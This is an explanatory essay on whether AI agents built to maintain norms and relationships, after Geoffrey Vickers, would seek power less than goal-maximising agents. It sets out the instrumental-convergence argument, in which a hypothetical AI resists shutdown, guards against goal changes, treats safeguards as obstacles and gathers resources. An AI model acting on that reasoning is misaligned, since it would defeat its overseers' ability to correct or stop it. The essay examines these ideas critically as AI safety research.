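# Could AI agents be built to maintain norms and relationships rather than pursue goals?

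## Goals, maximisers and instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals would find the same means useful, such as survival, resources and power. Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger people depend on it. A machine with a harmless purpose might still resist shutdown, or take what others need, because doing so serves that purpose. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its classic form between 2007 and 2012. They had in mind agents that choose actions based on their consequences.

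Much human work does not consist of pursuing goals. The systems thinker Geoffrey Vickers held that people who govern mostly keep relationships and standards within acceptable limits rather than drive towards ends. The proposal based on this view is to build AI agents that maintain conditions, relationships and norms (standards of conduct that members of a group hold each other to) rather than pursue goals. If this works, such agents would have less reason to seek power.

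### Agents, goals and utility

Computer scientists use the word "agent" broadly. The chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook applies it to anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. A robot vacuum cleaner qualifies even if it runs on a single rule that doesn't refer to the future: suck if this square is dirty, otherwise move to the other square.

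Other definitions are narrower. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses "AI agent" only for an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, handle tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, defines an intelligent system as one that is trying to achieve a goal. So whether an agent can do without goals depends partly on how "agent" is defined. The vacuum cleaner already does without them under the broad definition, but it is uncertain whether a highly capable agent could.

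A goal is a state of the world that an agent chooses its actions to bring about. Russell and Norvig give the example of a taxi at a road junction, where the correct turn depends on the passenger's destination. But many routes lead to that destination, and some are quicker or safer than others. A goal only separates outcomes that achieve it from those that don't, so the agent needs a finer measure to choose among the routes. A utility function provides one by giving every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The number need not measure pleasure or self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that someone may prefer to die so that their child can live. A utility function can represent that preference too.

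Agents rarely know what their actions will lead to, so they need a way to score actions whose outcomes are uncertain. The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability if the agent takes that action:

EU(A) = Σ P(outcome, given A) × U(outcome)

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Rain has a probability of 0.6. The walker rates being dry but burdened with an umbrella at 5, being wet at 0, and being dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home yields an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. The choice depends on the sizes of the gaps between the ratings as well as their order. If the ratings were 4, 2 and 8, the order would be the same, but leaving the umbrella at home would yield an average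 of 4.4 and taking it only 4, so the walker should leave it.

A maximiser is an agent that picks the available action with the highest expected score on some measure. Russell and Norvig imagine scoring a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it sucks up in a shift. A maximiser could score well by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it again. They recommend awarding a point for each clean square at each moment instead. This measure rewards keeping the floor clean, but the machine is still maximising. A designer can change what an agent aims at without changing how it chooses, or the reverse.

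Why take maximisers as the model of a capable agent in the first place? Expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to fit means to ends, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a companion entry on the theory's rivals. Much of its standing comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They put four conditions on an agent's preferences among gambles:

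- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if it ranks a first gamble at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, it ranks the first at least as high as the third.
- Continuity: for any three gambles in order of preference, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Independence: mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

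An agent that meets all four conditions ranks gambles as if by expected utility, for some utility function. Omohundro's talk gives an example of an agent that breaks the second condition. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy without ever becoming better off by their own standards.

One objection to the theory is that some goods cannot be compared at all, which would break the first condition. Philosophers also disagree about whether a utility function corresponds to anything real in the agent or only summarises its preferences. Russell and Norvig's two-square vacuum cleaner can behave rationally with no utility function in its program.

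### The convergence argument

The argument goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. Its standard illustration is a chess robot. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the robot a utility function that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins no games. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot would win 100 games if it kept running, and there is a one in ten chance that its owner unplugs it before the first. Leaving the plug alone then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Guarding the socket takes up the time of two games but cuts the risk to one in a hundred, which gives 0.99 × 98, or about 97. A maximiser therefore guards the socket, even though its utility function doesn't mention survival. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*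 (Omohundro, 2016) reports that the logic is simple enough for a nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the example into a general thesis. An agent's final goals are those it has for their own sake. Some things are useful for a wide range of final goals and situations because "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these things, whatever their final goals are.

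With its assumptions written out, the argument has four premises.

1. The agent cares about future outcomes.
2. Survival, resources and unchanged aims make those outcomes likelier.
3. The agent picks whatever makes those outcomes likelier.
4. Nothing the agent cares about weighs against doing so.

Therefore the agent will act to survive, gather resources and keep its goals unchanged, if necessary against the wishes of the people around it. Here, an agent "cares about" something if that thing affects how it ranks outcomes. The term doesn't imply that the agent has feelings.

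Bostrom's argument that an agent has reason to preserve itself first assumes that the agent's final goal extends some way into the future. An agent that ranked outcomes only by what happened within the current minute would have little reason to survive until next year.

Most of the detail in Omohundro and Bostrom supports the second premise. Bostrom argues that an agent that places no value on its own existence may still have reason to preserve it, since it can usually do more for its goal if it continues to exist. Survival may mean something unusual for software. A program that can copy itself does not need any particular machine, and Bostrom suggests that preserving its goals may matter more to such an agent than preserving its body.

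That is one reason the list includes keeping one's goals unchanged. Omohundro's chess robot would resist an engineer who tried to make it value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom allows exceptions. For instance, an agent might rewrite its own goals to become a more trustworthy bargaining partner, if others could inspect the change.

The chess robot can also use more resources, such as computing power to search for moves and money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Bostrom argues that, with mature technology, an agent could use space, time, matter and energy for almost any goal. He concedes that agents without such technology may often find that gathering more resources is not worth the effort, and that rivals with similar powers complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet understands well.

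*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) surveys a literature that it calls the "standard model". In that literature, power-seeking is an umbrella term for efforts to gain and hold influence over one's surroundings, including efforts to keep options open.

The third premise moves the argument from what would be useful to what the agent will do, and it draws on the idea of the agent as a maximiser. A maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected score, so it will use a useful means whenever doing so scores highest. In his talk, Omohundro applies this to safeguards too, arguing that a capable system will treat any barrier to changing its own code as another problem to solve if the change would serve its goal.

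The fourth premise matters more than its place at the end suggests. In Omohundro's example, the robot becomes a killer because nothing in its simple utility function puts a negative weight on murder. Omohundro never thought this had to be true of every machine. The 2007 paper uses the word "drives" for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and the 2013 post recommends building in cooperative goals, backed by laws and their enforcement. Recent critics of the thesis, including Thorstad (2026) in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, question the fourth premise because an agent may have other goals that conflict with self-preservation.

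Bostrom gives a reason not to take such goals for granted. The same paper defends an "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine care about people. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In the version retold in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the machine takes all the world's resources to make them, and humanity dies out. The column also questions whether anyone could simply insert a goal into an intelligent machine, because human intelligence is so closely bound up with human goals and upbringing.

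These arguments all concern hypothetical agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found them intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". An argument that is sound for a hypothetical chess robot may not apply to a real machine that does not meet one of its premises.

### A town's reservoir, run in two ways

Suppose a town council puts an AI agent in charge of the reservoir that supplies the town's water. The agent monitors the water level, inflow, weather forecast and demand, and it controls the gates and pumps. It can also send messages, order repairs and spend from a modest budget. Consider two versions of this agent with the same instruments and skill at forecasting and planning.

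The maximising version's utility function is the total volume of water delivered to the town over all future years. At every moment it picks the action with the highest expected total.

The maintaining version keeps the level within a band, say between 60 and 80 per cent full. Its setpoint (the value at which a regulator tries to hold a variable) is the middle of that band, 70 per cent. It also releases water each week, as the town has agreed with farmers downstream, and asks the council before changing that release. Keeping the level in the band is a maintenance aim, which means an aim to keep a condition true over time rather than reach it once.

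No amount of delivered water is enough for the maximising version. It values a high reservoir level only because it can deliver the stored water later. For the maintaining version, levels of 85 per cent and 55 per cent are both failures, and at 72 per cent it has nothing to correct.

The two versions also treat the farmers differently. Water released downstream never reaches the town, so the maximising version gives the agreement weight only when breaking it would affect the town's deliveries, for instance if the farmers won a court order that shut one of the gates. An engineer could add the farmers' water to the utility function as a second term, but the agent would then trade it against the town's water at whatever rate the engineer chose. The maintaining version has no such rate. It treats the release as due each week because the town agreed to it, and only the council can change it.

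Suppose the water level has fallen to 61 per cent in a dry August, and Friday's release would take it to 59. The maximising version works out whether releasing or withholding the water would deliver more over the years, and does that. It consults the council if the council knows something useful or might interfere. The maintaining version faces a conflict between keeping the level within the band and honouring the agreement. It asks the council what to do, and if the council rejects a change, it releases the water to the farmers on Friday.

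In an ordinary week, a dozen different gate settings would keep the level inside the band and still leave enough for the farmers. The maximising version picks the one with the highest expected total, but the maintaining version, as described so far, has no rule for choosing among them.

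## Vickers on governing as the maintenance of relationships

Geoffrey Vickers (1894–1982) turned to theory after about forty years in law and public administration. He fought in the First World War, became a partner in a London law firm, and ran economic intelligence for the British government in the Second World War. From 1942 to 1946 he sat on the London Passenger Transport Board. He then joined the National Coal Board, which took over about 750,000 workers from 800 companies in 1947. The Open University's *Systems explained Sir Geoffrey Vickers* describes him as a practitioner rather than an academic. His theory draws more on what he saw in these organisations than on measurement.

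The First World War also shaped the theory. In a passage quoted in *TB872*, a blog post by a student of systems thinking, Vickers recalled growing up in an England that "took stability for granted" and thought of order partly as a process that regulated itself and kept improving. The war changed his mind, and in his later writing he treated stability as something people have to keep working at.

### Setting standards rather than ends

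Vickers's main book, *The Art of Judgment* (1965), studies how public bodies make policy. Vickers thought that policymakers mostly set governing relations. They decide what relations an organisation should have with its customers, staff and lenders, and how far each relation may drift before someone has to act. On the usual account, by contrast, policymakers choose ends and officials find the means.

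Vickers used "norm" for any standard a regulator holds to. A minimum cash reserve and a rule against lying to the auditors are both norms in this sense. "Standard" is a clearer word for the cash reserve, because it doesn't concern anyone's conduct.

Setting relations differs from setting ends because the work of maintaining a relationship is never finished. A coal board can finish sinking a new shaft, but it has to keep getting on with the miners. *The Art of Judgement* (2013), a blogger's summary of the book's chapter on regulating institutions, reports Vickers's complaint about the "purpose-ridden man". If life consisted only of seeking goals, people would always be dissatisfied except for the brief moment when they reached one.

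The chapter's example is a local authority. Some of its departments do things for residents, while others only keep the authority in working order. Vickers called the second group's relations "metabolic", by analogy with a cow's digestion, which keeps the animal alive by processing whatever reaches its stomach. Outside bodies impose some of the authority's objectives and the authority chooses others, though most policies fall in between. The parts depend on one another, so a large change in one part affects all the others. For example, a council that freezes pay to protect its reserves may soon be short of teachers.

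According to the same summary, Vickers ended the chapter by saying that most policymaking is "threat-avoiding". Policymakers look for the threshold beyond which a system would change radically, and perhaps irreversibly, and try not to cross it. A board of this kind knows roughly how much debt would make its lenders stop lending to it, even if it has no ideal level of debt in mind.

### How an appreciative system works

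Vickers used the term "appreciative system", as in "appreciating a situation", for whatever in people's heads determines what they notice and how they value it. The system consists largely of categories for sorting experience and criteria for valuing it. Vickers called the system's state at any one time its "setting", and he thought groups and whole societies had appreciative systems as well as individuals.

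The system works in a cycle:

1. People notice some features of their situation and miss others, depending on what experience has taught them to look for. From what they notice they form a "reality judgment" about what is the case.
2. They compare this with their standards for what is desirable, right or at least acceptable, which gives a "value judgment". Many of these standards are tacit. People may discover that they hold one only when something strikes them as wrong.
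3. They make an "instrumental judgment" about what to do, and act to bring the relation back within its limits.
4. The experience changes what they look for and what they will accept, so they judge the next situation differently.

Much of this happens before anything has gone wrong. Vickers thought that deliberate action depends far more on "feed-forward", in which people mentally rehearse possible futures, than on feedback from events. He compared feedback to the return of an undelivered letter, from which the sender learns that something was wrong but often not what.

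The fourth step separates this cycle from a thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with a setting that somebody else chose. *Vickers' concept of 'relationship-maintenance' as an alternative to 'goal-seeking' models of organisation* (2005) argues that the two models differ in their notions of control. Vickers's regulators hold things to a standard and also revise the standard. Because the categories and criteria are connected, revising one is likely to shift others. In *Values, norms and policies* (1973), Vickers described the policymaker as someone who helps reshape the norms of the time and is only partly conscious of doing so.

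### A transport board in a bad year

Between 1953 and 1963, the number of cars entering central London each day more than doubled, from about 30,000 to 66,200, and the people who ran the buses had to respond. In an invented example, the bus board of a smaller city faces the same problem. It sells 100 million trips a year at £1 each, which exactly covers the £80 million cost of running the buses and the £20 million due to lenders.

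Then more people buy cars, and the number of trips falls to 92 million. The board notices an £8 million gap at once because it has always counted revenue. It has never recorded bus speeds, so it is slower to notice that traffic is also making the buses late.

The gap breaches the standard that revenue should cover the debt. But the board has other standards to keep. It regards £1.10 as the highest fare passengers will tolerate and 11 minutes as the longest acceptable wait at peak times. The last bus should leave no earlier than 10 p.m., and the lenders will let the board postpone up to £3 million of repayments in a year.

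No single remedy works. If the board raises the fare to £1.10 and 4 per cent of the remaining passengers stop using the buses, it will still be nearly £3 million short, with no room for another rise next year. Saving £8 million on running costs would mean about a tenth fewer buses, which would push the peak wait from 10 minutes to just over 11. So the board combines smaller measures. It raises the fare to £1.05, which loses 2 per cent of passengers, and saves £3 million by withdrawing the last few buses of the evening, which carry hardly anyone. Revenue is now about £94.7 million and running costs are £77 million, which leaves £17.7 million for the lenders, who agree to wait for the rest.

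| Relation | Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fare | at most £1.10 | £1.00 | £1.05 |
| Peak wait | at most 11 minutes | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Last bus | 10 p.m. or later | midnight | 10.30 p.m. |
| Repayments postponed | at most £3 million | none | £2.3 million |

The board never had to combine fares, waits and debt into one score. But as with the reservoir's gates, several other mixes of the three would also have stayed within the limits.

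The board's standards then begin to change. After a year most passengers have adjusted to the earlier last bus, and few board members still think of a midnight last bus as normal. The hospital complains that its cleaners can't get home after the late shift. The board used to judge a late-night bus by how many people were on it, and now it also asks whether they have any other way to travel. It has started to record bus speeds, and it lobbies the city about parking, which it once considered outside its responsibilities.

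A run of bad years would move the standards further. Vickers observed that a failing institution first relaxes its idea of what is acceptable, then gives up the relations that matter least to its survival, much as a freezing body risks its fingers to keep its core warm. The board might come to accept waits of 15 minutes, then 20, while still paying the lenders who could close it down.

### Simon's model and Checkland's use of Vickers

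Vickers developed his account in opposition to that of Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI. Simon treated management as making decisions in pursuit of goals. On this view, a problem is a gap between the present state and a desired one, and a manager looks for steps that will close it. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell built some of the earliest AI programs to work the same way.

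Vickers disputed Simon's assumption that somebody has already fixed the goal when the manager's work begins. He was not objecting to maximising, since Simon thought that managers usually "satisfice", or settle for an option that is good enough. Once the transport board has decided which evening buses to withdraw, finding the cheapest timetable for the rest is a problem of Simon's sort. Deciding whether the fare, the evening service or the lenders should give way is harder, and Simon's model assumes that this has already been done. *Why Great CEOs Manage Relationships, Not Just Goals*, an article from a training body called the Systems Thinking Alliance, reports that Vickers called the goal-seeking model "poverty-stricken".

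Peter Checkland, a systems scientist at Lancaster University, reached a milder version of the same view through consulting work. He recalls in *Soft Systems Methodology* (2000) that his team brought systems engineering methods to companies, and that these methods start by asking what the system is and what its objectives are. Often a company had a problem because these questions were hard to answer. He concluded that in human affairs the pursuit of given objectives is "the occasional special case".

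His example is the European Community's farm policy. The founding treaty set three equally important objectives: to raise productivity, safeguard farming jobs and serve consumers as well as possible. Progress towards any one sets back the other two, so the arguments never end.

Checkland's alternative, soft systems methodology, works without an agreed objective. The team builds several models of what people in the situation might be trying to do, each from a stated point of view. For the supersonic airliner Concorde, one model might treat the project as engineering and another as part of Britain's attempt to join the Common Market. People then use the models to question what is going on, until they find a change they can all accept, even if they still disagree about the reasons for it. Vickers's work gave Checkland a framework for studying the roles, norms and values of the people involved.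 But Checkland (1994), in *Systems theory and management thinking*, held that these ideas enrich goal-seeking models rather than replace them.

Checkland allows that one could describe the farm policy's objective as constantly adjusting a politically acceptable balance among its three aims. But he adds that this definition is not very useful for engineering, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to build a machine based on Vickers's ideas. The definition doesn't specify which balance is acceptable, and the people concerned find that out only by arguing about it.

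### Oakeshott's two kinds of association

The political philosopher Michael Oakeshott drew a related distinction in *On Human Conduct* (1975). In an "enterprise association", such as a firm, people come together to pursue a common purpose, and managers direct them towards it. In a "civil association", people share only a set of rules, which place conditions on how they pursue their own purposes. In Oakeshott's example, the law forbids lighting fires "arsonically" but doesn't forbid lighting fires in general. He thought modern European states were a mixture of both.

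Oakeshott's distinction doesn't match Vickers's exactly. Oakeshott would have classed the Coal Board as an enterprise because its job was to dig coal, however much time it spent keeping relations steady. Vickers's regulator also watches conditions in the world, such as debts and waiting times, and steps in when they drift, while Oakeshott's citizen has to watch only their own conduct.

This difference could matter a great deal for a machine. An AI whose job was to keep a town peaceful might find reasons to interfere with its residents in many ways, while an AI that only had to avoid breaching the peace itself would have no such reasons. However, Oakeshott's rules presuppose people who already want to do things. A machine with only rules would have no reason to act, so somebody would have to give it tasks, and those tasks might reintroduce goals.

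### From governments to machines

Vickers's theory is about people and their institutions. Carried over to AI, it suggests an argument with three premises:

1. People who govern mostly keep relationships and standards within limits, and only sometimes pursue ends.
2. This is part of the reason governments seldom run to extremes.
3. Engineers can build machines that act in the same way.

Therefore such machines would seldom run to extremes either, and seizing power is one of the extremes they would avoid.

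Much evidence supports the first premise. Most of a national budget goes on pensions, salaries, debt interest and other spending that governments committed themselves to years earlier. But governments also pursue goals, as when they fight wars or try to meet growth targets. The American government set out to put a man on the Moon and did it. Vickers's own wartime ministry had the clear goal of cutting off the German economy's supplies.

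It is too easy to defend the premise by arguing that these goals ultimately serve relationships, for instance that ministers want growth so that people have jobs and the state can pay its pensions. With a little ingenuity, anyone can redescribe a goal as a relationship (or a relationship as a goal, which is the basis of the objection that maintaining something is only another goal). If every goal counts as maintenance, we learn nothing from the premise about how governments behave.

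The premise is plausible as a description of how officials spend their days if it keeps the word "mostly" and admits exceptions. It is less convincing about the decisions with the largest consequences, since a war may take up only a few years of a country's history and still have more effect than decades of routine business. Vickers also generalised from public boards that had to keep services running, and these are likely to show more maintenance than, for example, a revolutionary government would. *Vickers' The Art of Judgement* (1995), a critical reassessment in the journal *Political Studies*, describes a return to the book as worthwhile but likely to be "a nostalgic journey".

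The second premise is weaker, because governments have many other reasons to stay moderate. Rivals resist them, voters can remove them, and their officials get tired, retire, and can attend to only a few things at once. None of these limits necessarily applies to software.

In 1981, for example, the Greater London Council cut London bus fares by about a third and charged the cost to local taxpayers. The Court of Appeal ruled the cut unlawful, which outraged many on the left (Law Gazette). Here the restraint came from outside the council that set the policy.

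But the court could not run the buses itself. After the House of Lords upheld the ruling, the council put fares up again, partly because councillors and officials regarded court rulings as binding. So outside checks may work only on people who already hold certain norms. This reply supports the second premise only slightly, because councillors who defied the courts could also expect penalties, and we can't tell from this case how much they complied out of respect for the law and how much out of fear.

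China's Great Leap Forward raises a similar difficulty. In 1958 the government set out to double steel production within a year. Local officials moved farm workers to makeshift furnaces, and the campaign contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. The case fits the view that governments go to extremes when one goal dominates, but it fits the rival explanation equally well, because China had no competitive elections or free press to stop the campaign.

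The outbreak of the First World War is an even harder case for the second premise. Vickers volunteered, and later explained that Germany had invaded Belgium, Britain had a treaty with Belgium, and so everyone stopped what they were doing and went to war. By this account Britain was upholding a relationship and a standard of conduct, and the war it joined killed millions. Maintenance can call for enormous force when somebody else breaks the relationship (states that arm purely in self-defence are a related case). Britain's war aims also grew well beyond freeing Belgium before the fighting ended, which weakens the reply that a maintaining government at least knows when to stop.

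Maintenance may still contribute to restraint, but for these reasons we can't tell how much from the record of human government. A machine without rivals, voters or fatigue would have to rely on that contribution alone.

Vickers's account of failing institutions also gives reason for caution about the third premise. He describes how institutions under threat protect their own survival and abandon their other obligations. A machine built to copy that pattern faithfully would do the same.

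The engineer would also have to decide who can change the standards. In the reservoir example, only the council could change the weekly release of water to the farmers, whereas Vickers's governors revise their own standards as they go along. An agent built like them might release a little less water in one dry summer, and after a few years treat the lower amount as the standard. Leaving all revision to the council would prevent this, but the agent would then be more like a thermostat than like the people Vickers described, so their record would be weaker evidence of how it would behave.

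## What it is to maintain something rather than attain it

One definition used by computer scientists treats the life of a system as a series of moments. An agent meets an attainment aim if a condition holds at some moment, and a maintenance aim only if the condition holds at every moment.

- Attain C: C holds at time t, for some t.
- Maintain C: C holds at time t, for every t.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) call attaining a condition "reachability" and maintaining one "safety". "Safety" is only a technical label here, since a machine that keeps people locked in a room forever satisfies the safety specification that they never leave.

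Suppose the town drains its reservoir for repairs and asks an agent to refill it to 70 per cent. Once the level reaches 70, the agent has succeeded, and nothing that happens later can change that. If the town instead asks it to keep the level between 60 and 80 per cent, the job is never finished, and the agent fails if the level leaves that range for even one day. Programmers build the same difference into their agents. According to *What is an intelligent system?* (2020), an agent discards an achievement goal once it has achieved it, but keeps a maintenance goal after the first success. Programmers call both "goals", but "aim" is a safer word because critics and defenders of maintaining agents disagree about whether maintaining is just one more goal.

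The strict definition is harsher than most people would want. If the level drops to 59 per cent for one afternoon, the agent has failed permanently, and the definition gives it no reason to bring the water back up. A looser version requires the level to return eventually whenever it leaves the band.

### Correcting an error

The simplest maintaining machines use feedback: they measure how far a variable is from its setpoint and push it back. Take a tank with a setpoint of 100 and a level of 80, and a regulator that corrects half the error at each step:

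next level = level + ½ × (100 − level)

The level goes from 80 to 90, then 95, then 97.5. The error halves each time, so the level gets arbitrarily close to 100 without reaching it. The regulator doesn't forecast anything or compare options, and it doesn't need to remember the previous level.

The regulator can still do harm. If it corrects by two and a half times the error instead of half, the level goes from 80 to 130, then 55, then 167.5, and the swings keep growing. A steady leak causes a different problem. If the tank loses 4 units at every step, the original regulator settles at 92, where correcting half the error exactly replaces the leak. It never gets back to 100, because it adds water only when the level is below 100.

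The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby thought that living things also work by feedback, with an extra layer. An animal stays alive only while certain quantities, which Ashby called essential variables, remain within limits. A man soon dies if his blood pressure falls from 120 to 30, but not if his hair is cut from four inches to one. Ashby defined survival as behaviour that keeps every essential variable within its limits, so survival is a maintenance aim in the strict sense.

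In the late 1940s Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to show how this could work. Each of its four units had a pivoted magnet on top and sent the other three units a current that grew as its magnet swung away from the centre. With some settings the currents brought all four magnets back to the centre, but with others the magnets swung further out. When a magnet had swung about 45 degrees, a switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The switches kept moving until the magnets settled.

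In one test the operator reversed a connection, so that the machine's corrections made its errors worse. The machine then switched through three new settings that failed before reaching a fourth that worked. An ordinary autopilot can't change its own settings this way. If a mechanic connects it to the wing flaps backwards, it will respond to a small roll by rolling the plane further, and keep doing so until the plane crashes.

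In another test, the operator joined two magnets with a glass fibre, and the homeostat reached settings that kept it stable. When the operator removed the fibre, the homeostat became unstable again, because those settings worked only with the fibre in place. So a machine that maintains something can come to depend on features of its surroundings that nobody meant it to rely on.

The homeostat had no foresight at either level. It also changed only its way of correcting, whereas Vickers's governors revise the limits as well.

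### What the good regulator theorem proves

A machine may have to understand what it regulates in order to maintain it well. If so, every capable maintaining agent would contain a model of its surroundings, which it might also use for planning. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved a narrower claim than their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, seems to make.

Conant and Ashby counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcomes are, and it is zero if the same thing happens every time. Suppose a regulator's actions in one state of the system sometimes lead to outcome A and sometimes to B. If A happens 60 per cent of the time overall and B 40 per cent, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the regulator shifts towards A in that state, so that the overall split becomes 70 to 30, the entropy falls to 0.88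 bits. A regulator that mixes outcomes within one state can always do better, so the best regulator produces a single outcome in each state. If several actions lead to that outcome, it can use just one of them. The result is a rule that assigns one action to each state of the system, and they call this rule a model.

Conant and Ashby admit that other regulators may do equally well without being models, and call them "unnecessarily complex". *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021), a blog post, objects that their proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so a device that only repeated its input would count as a model. Low entropy isn't the same as a good result, either. A commenter on the post imagines a regulator that does nothing while the streets fill with rubbish, and it counts as "good" because the outcome is the same every day. Another reader replied that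 Conant and Ashby only meant "good at keeping outcomes regular", which is fair, but few people who quote their paper's title mean that.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a version of the theorem that is closer to the original's title. They define a good regulator as one that keeps a system inside a "good set" of states forever, such as keeping a room between 19 and 25°C. They showed that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. The theorem covers every good regulator because it allows these beliefs to be trivial. A doorstop, for example, can be interpreted as having a single unchanging belief, that the door is in one of the positions where it will stay open.

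Wentworth's post also works out when a regulator must contain a model. The regulator must choose optimally, use information that arrives before it decides, and store no more of that information than it needs. The problems it faces later must also be varied enough that any difference in what it has learned could change its best choice. A thermostat doesn't meet these conditions, because it stores nothing and faces only one problem. An agent that ran a town's whole water supply would come closer, though it probably wouldn't meet all of them exactly. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes the original theorem's premises as very unlikely to hold in real settings, and finds little immediate use for the theorem with neural networks. So maintaining something well doesn't show that a machine can plan, and engineers have to look at how it does the maintaining.

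### Acting after a breach or before one

Virgo and colleagues' proof has a more practical use. A system that is in the good set now won't necessarily stay there, because some states in the set lead out of it. If the reservoir is at 61 per cent in a dry August and a release is due on Friday, the level is inside the band today but on its way out of it.

Programmers distinguish reactive maintenance, in which an agent restores a condition after it fails, from proactive maintenance, in which the agent acts when it predicts that the condition will fail. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013) describes both for agents whose programs represent beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Its example is a Mars rover that has to keep its battery at 10 per cent or more. The rover adopts the goal of recharging to 30 per cent if the charge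 falls below that level, or to 60 per cent beforehand if it predicts the fall.

Both responses are attainment goals, which the rover drops once it has recharged. The maintenance aim itself only requires the rover to monitor its battery and adopt these smaller goals when needed. An agent with a maintenance aim therefore still pursues goals some of the time, but they are temporary.

In *Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared the two methods in a simulation. Their rover visited up to 15 places on a 20-by-20 grid. Its battery held 40 units, each move used one, and the rover could recharge only at a central depot. The reactive rover had to keep more than 20 units, roughly enough to return to the depot from the farthest corner. The proactive rover only had to keep more than it needed to return from its current position. A rover five squares from the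 depot with 20 units left would therefore have breached the reactive limit, but could carry on under the proactive one.

Every version of the rover visited all its places, and proactive versions used less power than reactive ones when both used the same method. Better planning of the visits also mattered, since a reactive rover that searched through possible sequences of moves beat a proactive one with a simpler way of forecasting.

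Prediction can be very simple. Conant and Ashby describe a cow in a stream of icy air. Its skin senses the cold, and its body makes more heat before its blood has cooled at all. The cow doesn't have to plan, because the same warning sign always needs the same response. But whether the rover's battery will run out depends on where it chooses to go next, so it has to plan by working through its possible moves, seeing which of them end in a breach, and finding a way to prevent it. This need for planning makes proactive maintenance harder to build. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) reports that almost all the software platforms for such agents handled only the reactive kind.

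Planning makes a maintaining agent much more useful. A reservoir agent that opened the gates only after the water had passed 80 per cent would be bad at preventing floods. But an agent that searches for anything that might push the water level out of its target range could identify people as one of the causes.

### Is maintaining only another goal?

Critics can object that describing a task as maintenance changes nothing. If the reservoir agent has a utility function that counts the days on which the level is inside the band, it can maximise that count just as the vacuum cleaner maximised clean squares.

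The objection is right that a maintenance aim can take this form, but the obvious score, the number of days spent in the band, doesn't quite fit the strict definition. Suppose one plan is certain to leave the band for a single day this year. Another has a 90 per cent chance of never leaving it and a 10 per cent chance of leaving it for 100 days. The first plan scores 364 days and the second averages 355, so a maximiser chooses the first, even though that plan is certain to fail the strict aim of never leaving the band.

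A better score gives one point for each day before the first breach and nothing afterwards. Over an unlimited future, a run with no breach averages 1 point a day and any other run averages 0, so the expected average equals the probability of never leaving the band. Alur and colleagues proved that rewards of this type work for both attainment and maintenance aims.

They also proved that discounted rewards, which count for less the later they come, do not work in general. If the same daily point loses 1 per cent of its value each day, a run with no breach is worth 100. A plan with a 90 per cent chance of keeping the level in the band for ever, and which otherwise fails at once, is worth 90. A plan certain to fail after 500 days is worth about 99, so a maximiser chooses it. Whatever discount and rewards a designer fixes in advance, maximising them gives the wrong behaviour for some probabilities.

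The looser aim of always restoring the level later is more awkward. Alur and colleagues showed that no single scheme of average rewards captures it in every environment. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) has since given a translation into average rewards for aims of this kind. (Moral rules raise further difficulties, because many of them concern only the agent's own conduct.)

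So critics can write maintenance as a utility function if they choose the function carefully, but it doesn't follow that everything that maintains something is maximising that function. Ashby remarked that a medieval scholar would have described a pendulum as seeking the centre. That description fits the pendulum's movements, but we can't use it to predict what the pendulum would do if someone were about to cut its string.

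An agent can maximise, accept any plan that is good enough, or correct only the current error, whether it aims to attain something or to maintain it. The reservoir gives an example of each combination.

| How the agent chooses | Attain: refill to 70 per cent once | Maintain: stay between 60 and 80 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | Picks the plan with the highest chance of ever reaching 70 | Picks the plan with the highest chance of never leaving the band |
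| Accept what is good enough | Takes the first plan it finds with a 95 per cent chance of reaching 70 by spring | Takes the first plan it finds with a 95 per cent chance of staying in the band this year |
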